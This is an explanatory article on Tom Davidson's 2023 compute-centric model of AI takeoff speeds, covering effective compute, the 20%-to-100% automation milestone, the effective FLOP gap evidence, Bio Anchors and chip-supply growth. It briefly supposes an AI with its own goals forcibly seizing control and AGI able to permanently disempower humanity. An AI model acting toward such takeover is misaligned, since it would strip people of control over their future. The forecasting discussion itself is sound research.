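# The 2023 Compute-Centric Model of AI Takeoff Speeds and Its Interactive Playground

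## The question of takeoff speed and the methods available by 2022

The compute-centric model of AI takeoff speeds is a method for forecasting how fast artificial intelligence will improve as it approaches and passes human ability at mental work. Tom Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable, and that any organisation that made it a priority could do it within a year. His simulation gave a median of about three years, with an 80% range from under one year to more than twelve.

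The framework is called "compute-centric" because its main assumption is that what an AI system can do depends on how much computation went into training it and how good the training algorithms were. The distance of takeoff is how much more computation the 100% system needs than the 20% system, and Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much. The speed is how quickly developers add computation and improve algorithms. It rises during takeoff, partly because developers spend more and partly because AI that can already do some of the research helps with the rest.

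### Takeoff of capabilities and takeoff of impact

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, summarises his categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom started his clock at human-level AI and stopped it at superintelligence. Davidson starts much earlier, with AI that falls well short of people overall but could already add something like $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because he thinks the more important disagreement concerns the stretch before human level. (For the stretch after it, his guess is less than a year.)

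The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his text, distinguishes two meanings of "takeoff". Capabilities takeoff is the speed at which AI systems improve, and impact takeoff is the speed at which their effect on the world grows, whether economic, military or technological. Either can be faster than the other. Regulation and caution might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces for decades, so that capabilities took off quickly but impact slowly. Or regulation might keep AI's economic effect near zero until a system with its own goals forcibly took control, and nearly all of the impact would then arrive at once.

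Davidson thought impact was more important than capabilities and harder to forecast, but he built the model mainly for capabilities. The 20%-to-100% measure is about capabilities, since it covers what AI could automate rather than what people have actually handed over to it. In the post that announced his draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that takeoff would last around three years for capabilities, but that actual deployment would take around ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks if the AI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals people intended.

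The length of takeoff matters because preparation takes time. A short takeoff leaves fewer years between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which it is too late to act, and fewer people will be paying attention. Safety researchers get less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves, which is probably when their work is most useful. Progress also has less time to spread between companies and countries, so a single developer is more likely to end up with a decisive lead. The *Takeoff speeds report* qualifies these points with "all things equal", and a longer takeoff does not simply add time to prepare. For a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff also brings it sooner, because useful weaker systems appear earlier and have longer to help.

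### FLOP, orders of magnitude and growth rates

Developers train an AI system by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. One complete pass through this process is a training run, and its size is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. These counts are so large that they are written in powers of ten, so 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as many FLOP to train as its predecessor GPT-2, an increase of roughly 2.5 OOMs.

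Davidson assumes that an A100, an Nvidia chip common in AI work when he wrote, rents for about a dollar an hour and performs about 1e14 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 3e24 FLOP, a size developers had already reached, costs around $8 million. His best guess for AGI (AI, whether one system or many, that can readily perform about all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That would cost 2.8e18 dollars, some 28,000 times the world's annual output. No budget could cover this, so reaching AGI would depend mostly on cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

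Growth rates are therefore central to what follows. Davidson gives all of his as instantaneous rates, so a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years. It doubles every ln 2 / g, or 0.69/g, years. It grows by an order of magnitude (OOM) every 2.30/g years, or g/2.30 OOMs a year. An instantaneous rate of 69% thus doubles a quantity in one year, which is equivalent to annual growth of 100%.

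| Instantaneous growth rate | Doubling time | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 0.01 |
| 17% | 4.1 years | 0.07 |
| 28% | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| 69% | 1 year | 0.30 |
| 115% | 0.6 years | 0.50 |

This convention is useful because when quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If the number of operations that a dollar buys grows at 28% and the budget grows at 22%, the computation in the training run grows at 50%. Better algorithms add a third growth rate. An improvement that halves the FLOP needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the hardware. "Effective compute" is physical computation multiplied by this gain from algorithms.

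### Yudkowsky's question about returns

The idea that AI might speed up its own development long predates any attempt to quantify it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this as a question about returns on investment. If AI systems work on better algorithms and faster computers, does each round of improvement add enough ability to keep the process going?

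Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor for its vocabulary, not as evidence about AI. In his terms, self-improvement fizzles if returns are well below 1, looks like ordinary economic growth at a quickening rate if they are slightly above 1, and explodes if they are far above 1 on short timescales.

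Yudkowsky's most concrete calculation concerns Moore's law, the decades-long trend of regular doublings in computing power. He assumed a doubling time of 18 months. If the chip engineers were programs running on the chips, the next doubling would take only 9 months, the one after it 4.5, and so on. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... adds up to 36 months, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe this figure, but he concluded that progress in chips depends on the people who design them rather than on calendar time, so the historical trend would no longer hold once much faster designers arrived.

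He argued from this and from human evolution that growth would probably accelerate sharply, but he gave no rates and no date. He wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either", and noted that his median estimate and the researcher Carl Shulman's were 45 years apart. He expected a formal model to yield a handful of yes-or-no answers at best. He did think it worth studying how steep the improvement curve would be near human level, since that affects whether the world would have time to react. Davidson took up a similar question ten years later, and he says his framework can be seen as Yudkowsky's paper with quantitative predictions added.

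### Christiano's doubling test

In a 2018 blog post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to distinguish slow takeoff from fast that doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, and likewise completes an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In a slow takeoff, people would live through several years of growth averaging around 17%, far above the recent rate of about 3% a year, before growth reached 69%.

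The *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test using the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If doublings take 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. In David Roodman's estimates of historical output, the four doublings between the years 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and every later one has been below 2, so a ratio of 4 would have no precedent in the past nine centuries. Davidson still expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%.

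A takeoff that passes the test for "slow" can still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which AI output triples every year and is added to human output. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1 and the total rose from 1.01 to 2, which ordinary growth in human output would turn into a full doubling. The economy has met Christiano's condition, even though AI output grew from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

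*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that "slow" came to mean smooth in this debate, although a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson thinks that Christiano argued well for continuity, but that continuity does not determine the speed. World output is also a weak gauge of takeoff in practice, since economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

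### Bio Anchors and its three trends

By 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had written a long report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The report is generally known as Bio Anchors because it estimates the necessary computation partly by comparison with brains and evolution. It provided a quantitative forecast that work on takeoff speed could build on, though it didn't address takeoff speed itself.

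*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Davidson, describes three core parts of this forecasting method. The most subjective is a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, which includes some probability that no amount would be enough. The distribution is wide partly because of uncertainty about "horizon length", the time a system must think before it can learn from a piece of training data. Training takes comparatively little compute if a few seconds are enough, but about 5 orders of magnitude more if the system must think for a month. The other two parts are the exponential fall in the compute requirement as algorithms improve, and the growth of the largest training run as hardware improves and budgets rise. The forecast date is when the largest training run becomes big enough to meet the requirement.

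According to Davidson, operations per dollar double every 2.5 years, algorithms improve at the same pace, and spending on the largest run grows at only 3% a year once it has reached about $200 billion. These annual growth rates of 28%, 28% and 3% add up to 59%, or a quarter of an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes about sixteen years. He also calculates that, on Bio Anchors' trends, transformative AI arrives in 2043 if it requires 1e33 FLOP, in 2050 if it requires 1e36 and in 2062 if it requires 1e39. The last two dates imply the same rate, with 3 OOMs taking twelve years.

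Bio Anchors treats all three trends as functions of the date, so nothing an AI system does before the lines cross can change them. In the model, a system able to take over half of the world's office work would have no effect on chip prices, algorithms or research budgets. Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of extrapolation in the case of Moore's law. Bio Anchors therefore omits the help that AI short of AGI would give to further progress. It also gives a date but no duration, because it has a single threshold and no earlier milestone to measure from.

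Davidson kept the distribution of training requirements but replaced the trends with a model in which hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending. He used semi-endogenous growth models, in which each further advance is harder to find than the last. He also added a lower threshold, for AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and let such systems do part of the research from then on. With these changes, the median year for AGI moves from 2053 to 2043.

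He came to the subject from economics. In 2021 he wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on whether advanced AI could drive explosive economic growth, and the later work adopts its premise that sufficiently advanced AI would raise growth dramatically.

### Who built the framework

Davidson credits Carl Shulman, whose forecasts Yudkowsky had tried to reconcile with his own, with introducing many of the core ideas. Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, turned the model into code and built the website where anyone can run it. Davidson released a draft and the website in January 2023. In March he presented the draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at an event hosted by its acting director, Ben Garfinkel. GovAI's recording is available as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says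 About Takeoff Speeds*. The final text, which consists of a summary and three further parts, came out on 27 June 2023. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra gave feedback on it.

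## How the start, the end and the distance between them were defined

To add a lower threshold to Bio Anchors, Davidson had to define what it means for AI to be partway to human level and place that point on the same scale of computation used for AGI.

### Effective compute

The scale rests on the assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Davidson imagines giving that year's experts that much computation and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. His best guess of 1e36 FLOP is about 300 billion times the largest training run he knew of in July 2022, which used 3e24 FLOP. He also assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current machine learning, so the framework doesn't cover the possibility that AGI needs a wholly new paradigm.

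On this assumption better algorithms have only one effect, which is to lower the amount of computation needed. If current algorithms need a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, the level of software is 10. The effective compute of a training run is then

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

A training run of 1e26 physical FLOP at a software level of 10 amounts to 1e27 effective FLOP, which is how many physical FLOP developers in 2020 would have needed to train an equally capable system.

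Using one multiplier for all algorithmic progress is a simplification. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work argued that the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the run. The reviewer's example compares two language model designs, the LSTM and the newer transformer, using measurements by Droppo and Elibol. The two perform equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP, and above that transformers improve faster. If a transformer is trained with C units of computation, each 3.5e18 FLOP, an LSTM needs C^1.18 of the same units to match it. Matching a transformer run of 1e24 FLOP therefore takes an LSTM about 10 times as much computation, and matching a run of 1e36 takes about 1,400 times as much. Nobody has tested the curve anywhere near 1e36, so the 1,400 is only an illustration. But if algorithms do behave this way, a software level estimated from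 today's runs would understate the gain at AGI scale by a factor of nearly 150, and three such changes of design would raise that factor into the millions.

The base year also differs slightly between documents. Davidson counts in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, whereas Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the AGI requirement in 2022 FLOP. Davidson assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, so 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms equals about 1.7e36 with 2020 algorithms. This difference of a quarter of an order of magnitude is negligible next to the uncertainty in the 1e36 estimate. The distance of takeoff is a ratio of two amounts, so the choice of base year doesn't affect it as long as both amounts use the same one.

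### The share of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that they could in principle do remotely or that the brain does. This covers nearly all office work and much manual work. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do next, but not when turning the wrench.

Some tasks matter more than others, so the *Takeoff speeds report* weights each one by what people earned from it in 2020:

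weight of task T = (total pay earned while performing T) / (total pay earned).

A worker's pay for a task is the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly wage. Someone who earns $40 an hour and writes emails for five hours a week adds $200 a week to the numerator for email. Davidson uses "task" to mean tasks at the lowest level, the subtasks of subtasks, so that he doesn't have to deal with tasks that AI can only partly perform.

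A task that becomes very cheap to perform usually earns a smaller share of total pay, so with up-to-date weights the automated share could shrink because automation had succeeded. Keeping the weights at their 2020 values avoids this. The reviewer gave machine translation as a possible example, since its value today may look artificially low because the software is so cheap and reliable. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice of year matters. Davidson's January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, used 2022 values, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account of the simulation, uses shares of output in 2020. A drawback of fixed weights is that they leave out work that nobody did in 2020, even if AI goes on to do a lot of it.

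A task counts only if AI can "readily" perform it. Suppose an AI could handle an insurer's claims, but only after the insurer had spent three years reorganising its records. The AI can't readily perform this task, because the reorganisation would take more than a year even if the insurer made it a priority. The percentage therefore depends on how workplaces operate as well as on how capable AI is.

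Davidson also separates what AI can readily perform from what it could readily automate. AI can perform 20% of tasks if it is good enough at them, even if there is only enough computation to run a single copy. Automating those tasks also requires enough runtime compute (the computation that runs trained systems) to replace everyone who does them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only if it could write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson defines AGI by what AI can perform but measures takeoff by what it could automate.

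The distinction between capability and automation makes little difference under Davidson's best guesses. He estimates that training AGI takes 1e36 effective FLOP and that running one copy takes 1e16 FLOP a second with 2020 algorithms. If the training run lasts four months, or about ten million seconds, it uses 1e29 FLOP a second, so the same chips could run about 10 trillion copies. If AGI took only 1e28 FLOP to train, the same calculation would give 100,000 copies. Automation would then lag behind capability, because that is far too few to replace the world's workers.

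He leaves the cost of running AI out of both measures. A common estimate of the human brain's computation is 1e15 FLOP per second, which ten A100 chips could supply for about $10 an hour, and prices were falling. He therefore expects AI to be cheaper than people at a task by the time it can perform it. However, a rush for chips could push prices up, and the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

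### Why the clock starts at 20%

Davidson calls his starting point "fairly arbitrary", but he gives reasons for not setting it much lower or higher. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, that are weak evidence of its general ability. By 50% it might already have transformed the world, so the measurement would start too late to be useful.

At the 20% mark, AI could do work worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour. This estimate is probably too high in counting physical work that AI would leave undone, and too low in assuming that AI would produce no more than the people it replaced. At the end point, where AI could automate 100% of cognitive tasks, AI systems could together replace all human mental work. Davidson thinks AI would very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently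 by then, if it wanted to.

The *Takeoff speeds report* considers measuring takeoff as the time it takes annual GDP growth to go from 5% to 20%. GDP growth would have been easier to observe, but GDP can stay flat while AI becomes far more capable. Building a house, for example, takes materials and machinery that more thinking can't replace. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with no new machinery or technology multiplies output by only about four according to the long report, or six according to the summary. A tenfold increase in the number of AGIs might then raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

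The task share avoids this problem, but it is much harder to observe. Davidson admits that such measures risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

### Evidence for the effective FLOP gap

Davidson calls the distance of takeoff the effective FLOP gap. It is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the effective compute needed to train the 20% system. He ranks it second, after the AGI training requirement, among the inputs that are both important and uncertain.

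He explains it with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and chess are on low ground, while science and art are higher up. If each task takes up an area proportional to its pay in 2020, the gap is how much further the water has to rise to cover the rest of the land once it covers a fifth. Height means difficulty for AI, which may be quite different from difficulty for people.

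**The upper limit.** AI in 2022 could not readily perform 20% of tasks, so the 20% system must need more computation than the largest run at the time. Davidson's summary takes an AGI requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a past run of 3e24 and concludes that the gap must be under 7.5 OOMs. The 7.5 is an arithmetic error, because the ratio is 3.3e11, or 11.5 OOMs, which the long report correctly rounds to 12. (A limit of 7.5 would follow from a run of 3e28, which the long report derives by extrapolating AI's economic value.) The summary then says that even a run 300 times larger than the past one, about 1e27 FLOP, wouldn't reach 20%, and that this tightens the limit to 9 OOMs, which is tighter than 11.5 but looser than 7.5. Davidson's table of evidence uses the 9, so the error doesn't affect his estimate.

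Effective compute increased 300-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, with a factor of 100 from more computation and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Davidson tried both models and guessed that it would take two more improvements of that size, or 5 orders of magnitude in total, to get from 20% of language tasks to all of them. In the long report he cuts this to about 4, because later research at DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, found a more efficient way to divide computation between model size and training data. Davidson presents the estimate only as an impression of how much better one chatbot-like system is than another.

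He also looked at the board game Go, where there are proper measurements. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training computation gave DeepMind's Go program between 300 and 700 points, so covering that range would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Counting only players good enough to earn money from the game roughly halves this estimate.

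The reviewer thought that this kind of evidence was irrelevant. The gap runs from the tasks that are easiest for AI to those that are hardest, and progress within Go shows only how fast AI improves at one skill. AI had already passed the best human players at Go when it had barely started on many other kinds of work, so the overall gap can be very wide even if the range within each skill is narrow.

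**Differences between kinds of task.** The reviewer would have relied on this evidence most. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how well future GPT models would score on a set of language benchmarks. In his extrapolation, models passed 90% on the easiest benchmark 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson reduced this to 3 because training methods had improved, then added 2 because paid work varies far more than language tests do. Researchers had also picked the benchmarks to challenge the models of the day, which narrows the spread. The total of 5 OOMs therefore rests partly on the extrapolation and partly on Davidson's judgement of how unrepresentative the benchmarks are.

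The gap could be even wider for work that AI has to learn by trial and error. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is about the same size as the first GPT model but took about 20,000 times as many FLOP to train, or about 4 OOMs more. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others need only training like GPT's, this difference could add to the spread between language tasks. Davidson considers a gap of 8 OOMs plausible for this reason.

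A looser comparison is with 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Davidson suggests that machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time without coming close to doing all of them. AI might likewise take over 20% of the tasks of 2020 using methods that don't bring it close to AGI.

**Training on long tasks.** The horizon length in Bio Anchors also points to a wide gap. If horizons of a few seconds are enough to reach 20% but AGI needs horizons of a month or more, the gap is over 5 OOMs. Davidson gives this less weight than most of the other evidence because he doubts how useful the concept is and doesn't know whether the two systems would differ so much in how they learn. He would give it more weight if training AGI takes a very large amount of compute.

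### Brain size and IQ

The main evidence for a small gap comes from human brain size and IQ. Davidson read several studies of the correlation between brain volume and IQ and concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 increases of 10% (1.1^24 ≈ 10), so it would add about 110 points. He supposes that an increase from IQ 45 to IQ 155 would take someone from being able to do less than a fifth of paid cognitive work to being able to do practically all of it.

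To apply this to AI, he treats model size as equivalent to brain size. Under the Chinchilla results, a model ten times larger should also train on ten times more data, which takes 100 times the computation, or 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't get ten times more experience. If he instead compares computation over a lifetime of learning, a brain ten times larger uses only ten times as much, and the gap falls to 1 OOM. If he also narrows the range to IQ 70–125, the gap falls to 0.5 OOMs.

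Each step of this argument could be wrong. The correlation comes from people whose brains differ modestly in size, and Davidson extends it to a tenfold difference, which he calls "extrapolating heroically". IQ scores rank people against one another, so it isn't clear what 110 extra points would mean for a machine. The reviewer also questioned the estimate of 2 OOMs, knowing of no evidence that individuals with more cortical neurons spend longer learning than others of their species. Without such evidence, the estimate should halve. The pattern does seem to hold between species: cats understand at about two weeks of age that a hidden object still exists, while humans, with about 65 times as many cortical neurons, understand this at about eight months.

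A more basic problem is that IQ treats ability as a single quantity, while AI can be excellent at one task and very bad at another. Davidson acknowledges this, noting that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The reviewer suggested plotting tasks on a chart, with the IQ a person needs for each task on one axis and how hard it is for machines relative to people on the other. A growing brain moves only along the first axis, but AI has to cover the whole chart, which should take longer. The brain data therefore give a minimum for the gap, possibly far below the true value. The reviewer allowed that AI might instead become strong enough in some areas to make up for its weaknesses in others, as human ingenuity makes up for our being slower than cheetahs.

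Comparisons with animals have the same weakness, and the result depends heavily on the animal. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If that difference and a similar gain from better "software" explain why humans can do all human work while chimpanzees can't do even 20% of it, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. Davidson also considers rats, which he thinks might conceivably manage 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. That comparison gives a gap of 4 to 6 OOMs. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but nobody knows what either animal could do under such selection.

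### Jobs that resist partial automation

One argument for a small gap doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity. Giving a presentation, for example, involves researching the subject, planning, writing, checking and speaking. An AI that can write from a plan helps little if someone must first spend hours putting the plan into a form it can use. Employers might therefore get little out of AI until it can do nearly the whole job.

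The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with an economy of 100 basic tasks. Each job uses 90 of them, and it isn't worth automating any part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, hardly any job changes until it has mastered almost nine-tenths of them, and then all the jobs change at about the same time. In that case, AI that can readily do 20% of the work would be almost as hard to build as AI that can do everything.

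Employers can usually get round such obstacles by reorganising the work. Davidson cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's 2018 finding that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate, but that realising the benefit usually requires redesigning the job. Redesign tends to take decades, whereas Davidson's definition of "readily" allows only one year. The argument is therefore strong for the gap as he defines it, but weaker as a claim about how far apart the underlying abilities are, because the 20% system would arrive earlier under a definition that allowed more time.

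### How the evidence became four orders of magnitude

The long report gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5. The estimates from brain size are higher here than in the calculations above because Davidson raised them to allow for AI's uneven abilities.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Tighter upper limit | 3 |
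| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Training on long tasks | Over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |

The weighted average of the five numerical estimates is 4.2 if "over 5" is counted as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. Davidson settled on 4, with anything from 1 to 8 possible. He would lower this to 2 or 3 if AGI needed only 1e30 FLOP, since AI in 2022 would then be closer to AGI. He would raise it to 5 or 6 if AGI needed 1e38 FLOP or more.

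The reviewer objected to averaging these figures, and the objection seems right because several of them are minimums. If brain size implies a gap of at least 2 OOMs and benchmarks imply at least 5, the gap is at least 5, not 3.5. Without the averaging, brain size no longer lowers the estimate, and the case for a gap as small as 4 depends mostly on how hard it is to automate part of a job, which Davidson discusses but doesn't quantify. The reviewer concluded that if a model like Davidson's is broadly correct, takeoff could well be slower than it predicts.

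### From the gap to a level of automation

Together, the AGI requirement and the gap imply that AI can perform 100% of cognitive tasks when the largest training run reaches 1e36 effective FLOP, and 20% when it reaches 1e32. Davidson interpolates the shares in between. If the share rose evenly with each order of magnitude, AI could perform 40% of tasks at 1e33, 60% at 1e34 and 80% at 1e35. Ability doesn't jump suddenly on such a path, so takeoff can be abrupt only if effective compute grows very quickly or the gap is small.

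Davidson holds the AGI requirement fixed and measures the gap backwards from it. Widening the gap to 6 OOMs therefore leaves the requirement for AGI at 1e36 and lowers the requirement for the 20% system to 1e30. Useful AI then arrives earlier, which makes AGI arrive sooner too.

### Whether anyone can tell when AI reaches 20%

Davidson's conversion of automation into money gives a rough way to estimate how much AI can automate. If automating 20% of cognitive tasks adds $10 trillion a year, automating 1% adds about $0.5 trillion. In 2023 he cited estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the AI market and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

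Revenue is a poor substitute for either quantity in this comparison, even with newer figures. A firm that pays $1,000 for AI to do $10,000 worth of work adds only $1,000 to AI companies' revenue, and competition between those companies would lower the price further. Some revenue also comes from uses that replace no 2020 task, such as generating pictures that nobody would have paid an artist to draw. Most importantly, the milestone concerns what organisations could do within a year if they made it a priority, while revenue reflects only what they have already done. Revenue in the trillions would be good evidence that AI had passed the first few per cent, but AI could also have passed that point while revenue was low.

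A direct measurement would mean listing the tasks done in 2020 with each one's share of pay, then judging whether employers could profitably hand each task to AI within a year. The pay shares could in principle come from records, but the judgement depends on predicting the results of a year's work that nobody has yet done. Two careful surveys of the same economy could therefore disagree about whether AI was at 10% or 20%.

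Some later forecasts have used narrower milestones. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, covers only AI research and development. A percentage of that work can't be converted into Davidson's percentage of the whole economy, because AI may be much better or much worse at AI research than at other jobs. METR also makes the deliberately conservative assumption that the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it. If Davidson's 100% endpoint were taken literally, takeoff would never end in such a model, so comparing the two requires a cut-off such as 99%.

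## How fast human spending alone would close the distance

Davidson starts with a simple calculation, which he calls a toy model, of how quickly training runs would cover the 4 OOMs between the 20% system and AGI. He assumes that nobody puts the new AI systems to work and that developers use them only for demonstrations. Under that assumption, he estimates that takeoff would last about eight years.

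Effective compute is the product of software, FLOP per dollar (FLOP/$) and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson also splits the dollars into what the world spends on computation and the share of this that goes into the largest training run:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP/$ + growth of world chip spending + growth of the largest run's share.

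Software and FLOP/$ improve through research. Chip spending depends on how fast factories can expand, and the share depends on how many of the world's chips one developer can gather and use together.

### Wake-up

When Davidson wrote, chipmakers worldwide took in about $550 billion a year and spent about $70 billion of it on research. The market for AI chips was probably around $20 billion. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares these sums with the tens or even hundreds of trillions of dollars a year that Davidson thinks AI could add to the world economy before it reaches AGI. He concludes that investors and governments had not yet grasped what AI could do. Davidson calls the point at which they do "wake-up" and expects spending to grow about as fast as it can from then on.

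Wake-up comes, at the latest, when AI is producing trillions of dollars a year. Davidson thinks it will probably come much earlier, once impressive demonstrations show that AI could automate large parts of office work. In the full simulation, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. In the toy model, it has already happened when takeoff starts at 20% of tasks, which seems reasonable because AI worth $10 trillion a year would be hard to overlook.

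The model's weakness here is that it assumes when investors act and how fast spending then grows, without explaining either. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" and describes his growth rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Some later models instead derive investment from what investors stand to gain.

### World chip production

Davidson expects chip production to be the limit after wake-up, because buyers will want more chips than factories can make. He therefore treats growth in chip spending as growth in the number of chips. He ignores extra spending that comes from buyers bidding up the price of the same chips, since it adds no computation.

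The *Takeoff speeds report* looks at four precedents for how fast production might grow. Revenue across the semiconductor industry grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2020, but weak demand may have held it back. Demand limited TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, less because it could take business from rivals. Its revenue grew 14% a year over the decade to 2021 and 29% a year over the last two years of that decade. Its workforce grew only 8% a year, though, and Davidson doubts that output could keep growing at 30% for long without faster hiring.

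In the Second World War, most of the countries involved increased munitions production by 20% to 45% a year. They did this largely by converting existing factories, which isn't possible for advanced chips. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories could double in that time, production would grow at 14% to 35% a year.

Davidson sets aside the industry-wide figure as the least informative. He draws annual growth estimates of 15–30% from TSMC, 20–30% from munitions and 10–25% from building times. The midpoints average 22%, which would double the number of chips about every three years. He would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%. Growth stops when the world spends 10% of its output on computation, but in his simulations AGI usually arrives before that.

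### The share of chips in one training run

A developer can also enlarge a training run by using more of the chips that already exist. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, estimated how much computation the world's chips could do in a year if they ran nonstop. Separate graphics processors, the kind developers use for AI, could do about 2e28 FLOP. Including the processors in phones and other devices raised the total to about 2e29. Davidson thinks these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

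He guesses that one training run could use at most about 10% of the year's total, for example by taking 30% of the world's computation for four months. This gives a maximum of 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP. The largest run at the time had used about 3e24 FLOP, so training runs could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude without any additional chips.

Some of this room disappears before takeoff begins. Davidson expected the cost of the largest run to rise 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's stock of suitable chips grew only fivefold. The largest run's share of those chips would then rise 80-fold, or almost 2 OOMs, leaving 1 to 2 OOMs of room. Training his 20% system takes 1e32 effective FLOP, but he expected a billion-dollar run in 2030 to reach only 2e29. Takeoff would therefore start after 2030, when little room was left, and the toy model assumes 1 OOM.

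From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, an instantaneous rate of 210% a year. Davidson subtracts 30 percentage points for cheaper hardware and 30 for a larger supply of chips, which leaves 150% a year for growth in the share of chips used on the largest run. He expects slower growth after wake-up because it is hard to make very large numbers of chips work efficiently on a single run, and manufacturers might struggle to switch from other chips to AI chips.

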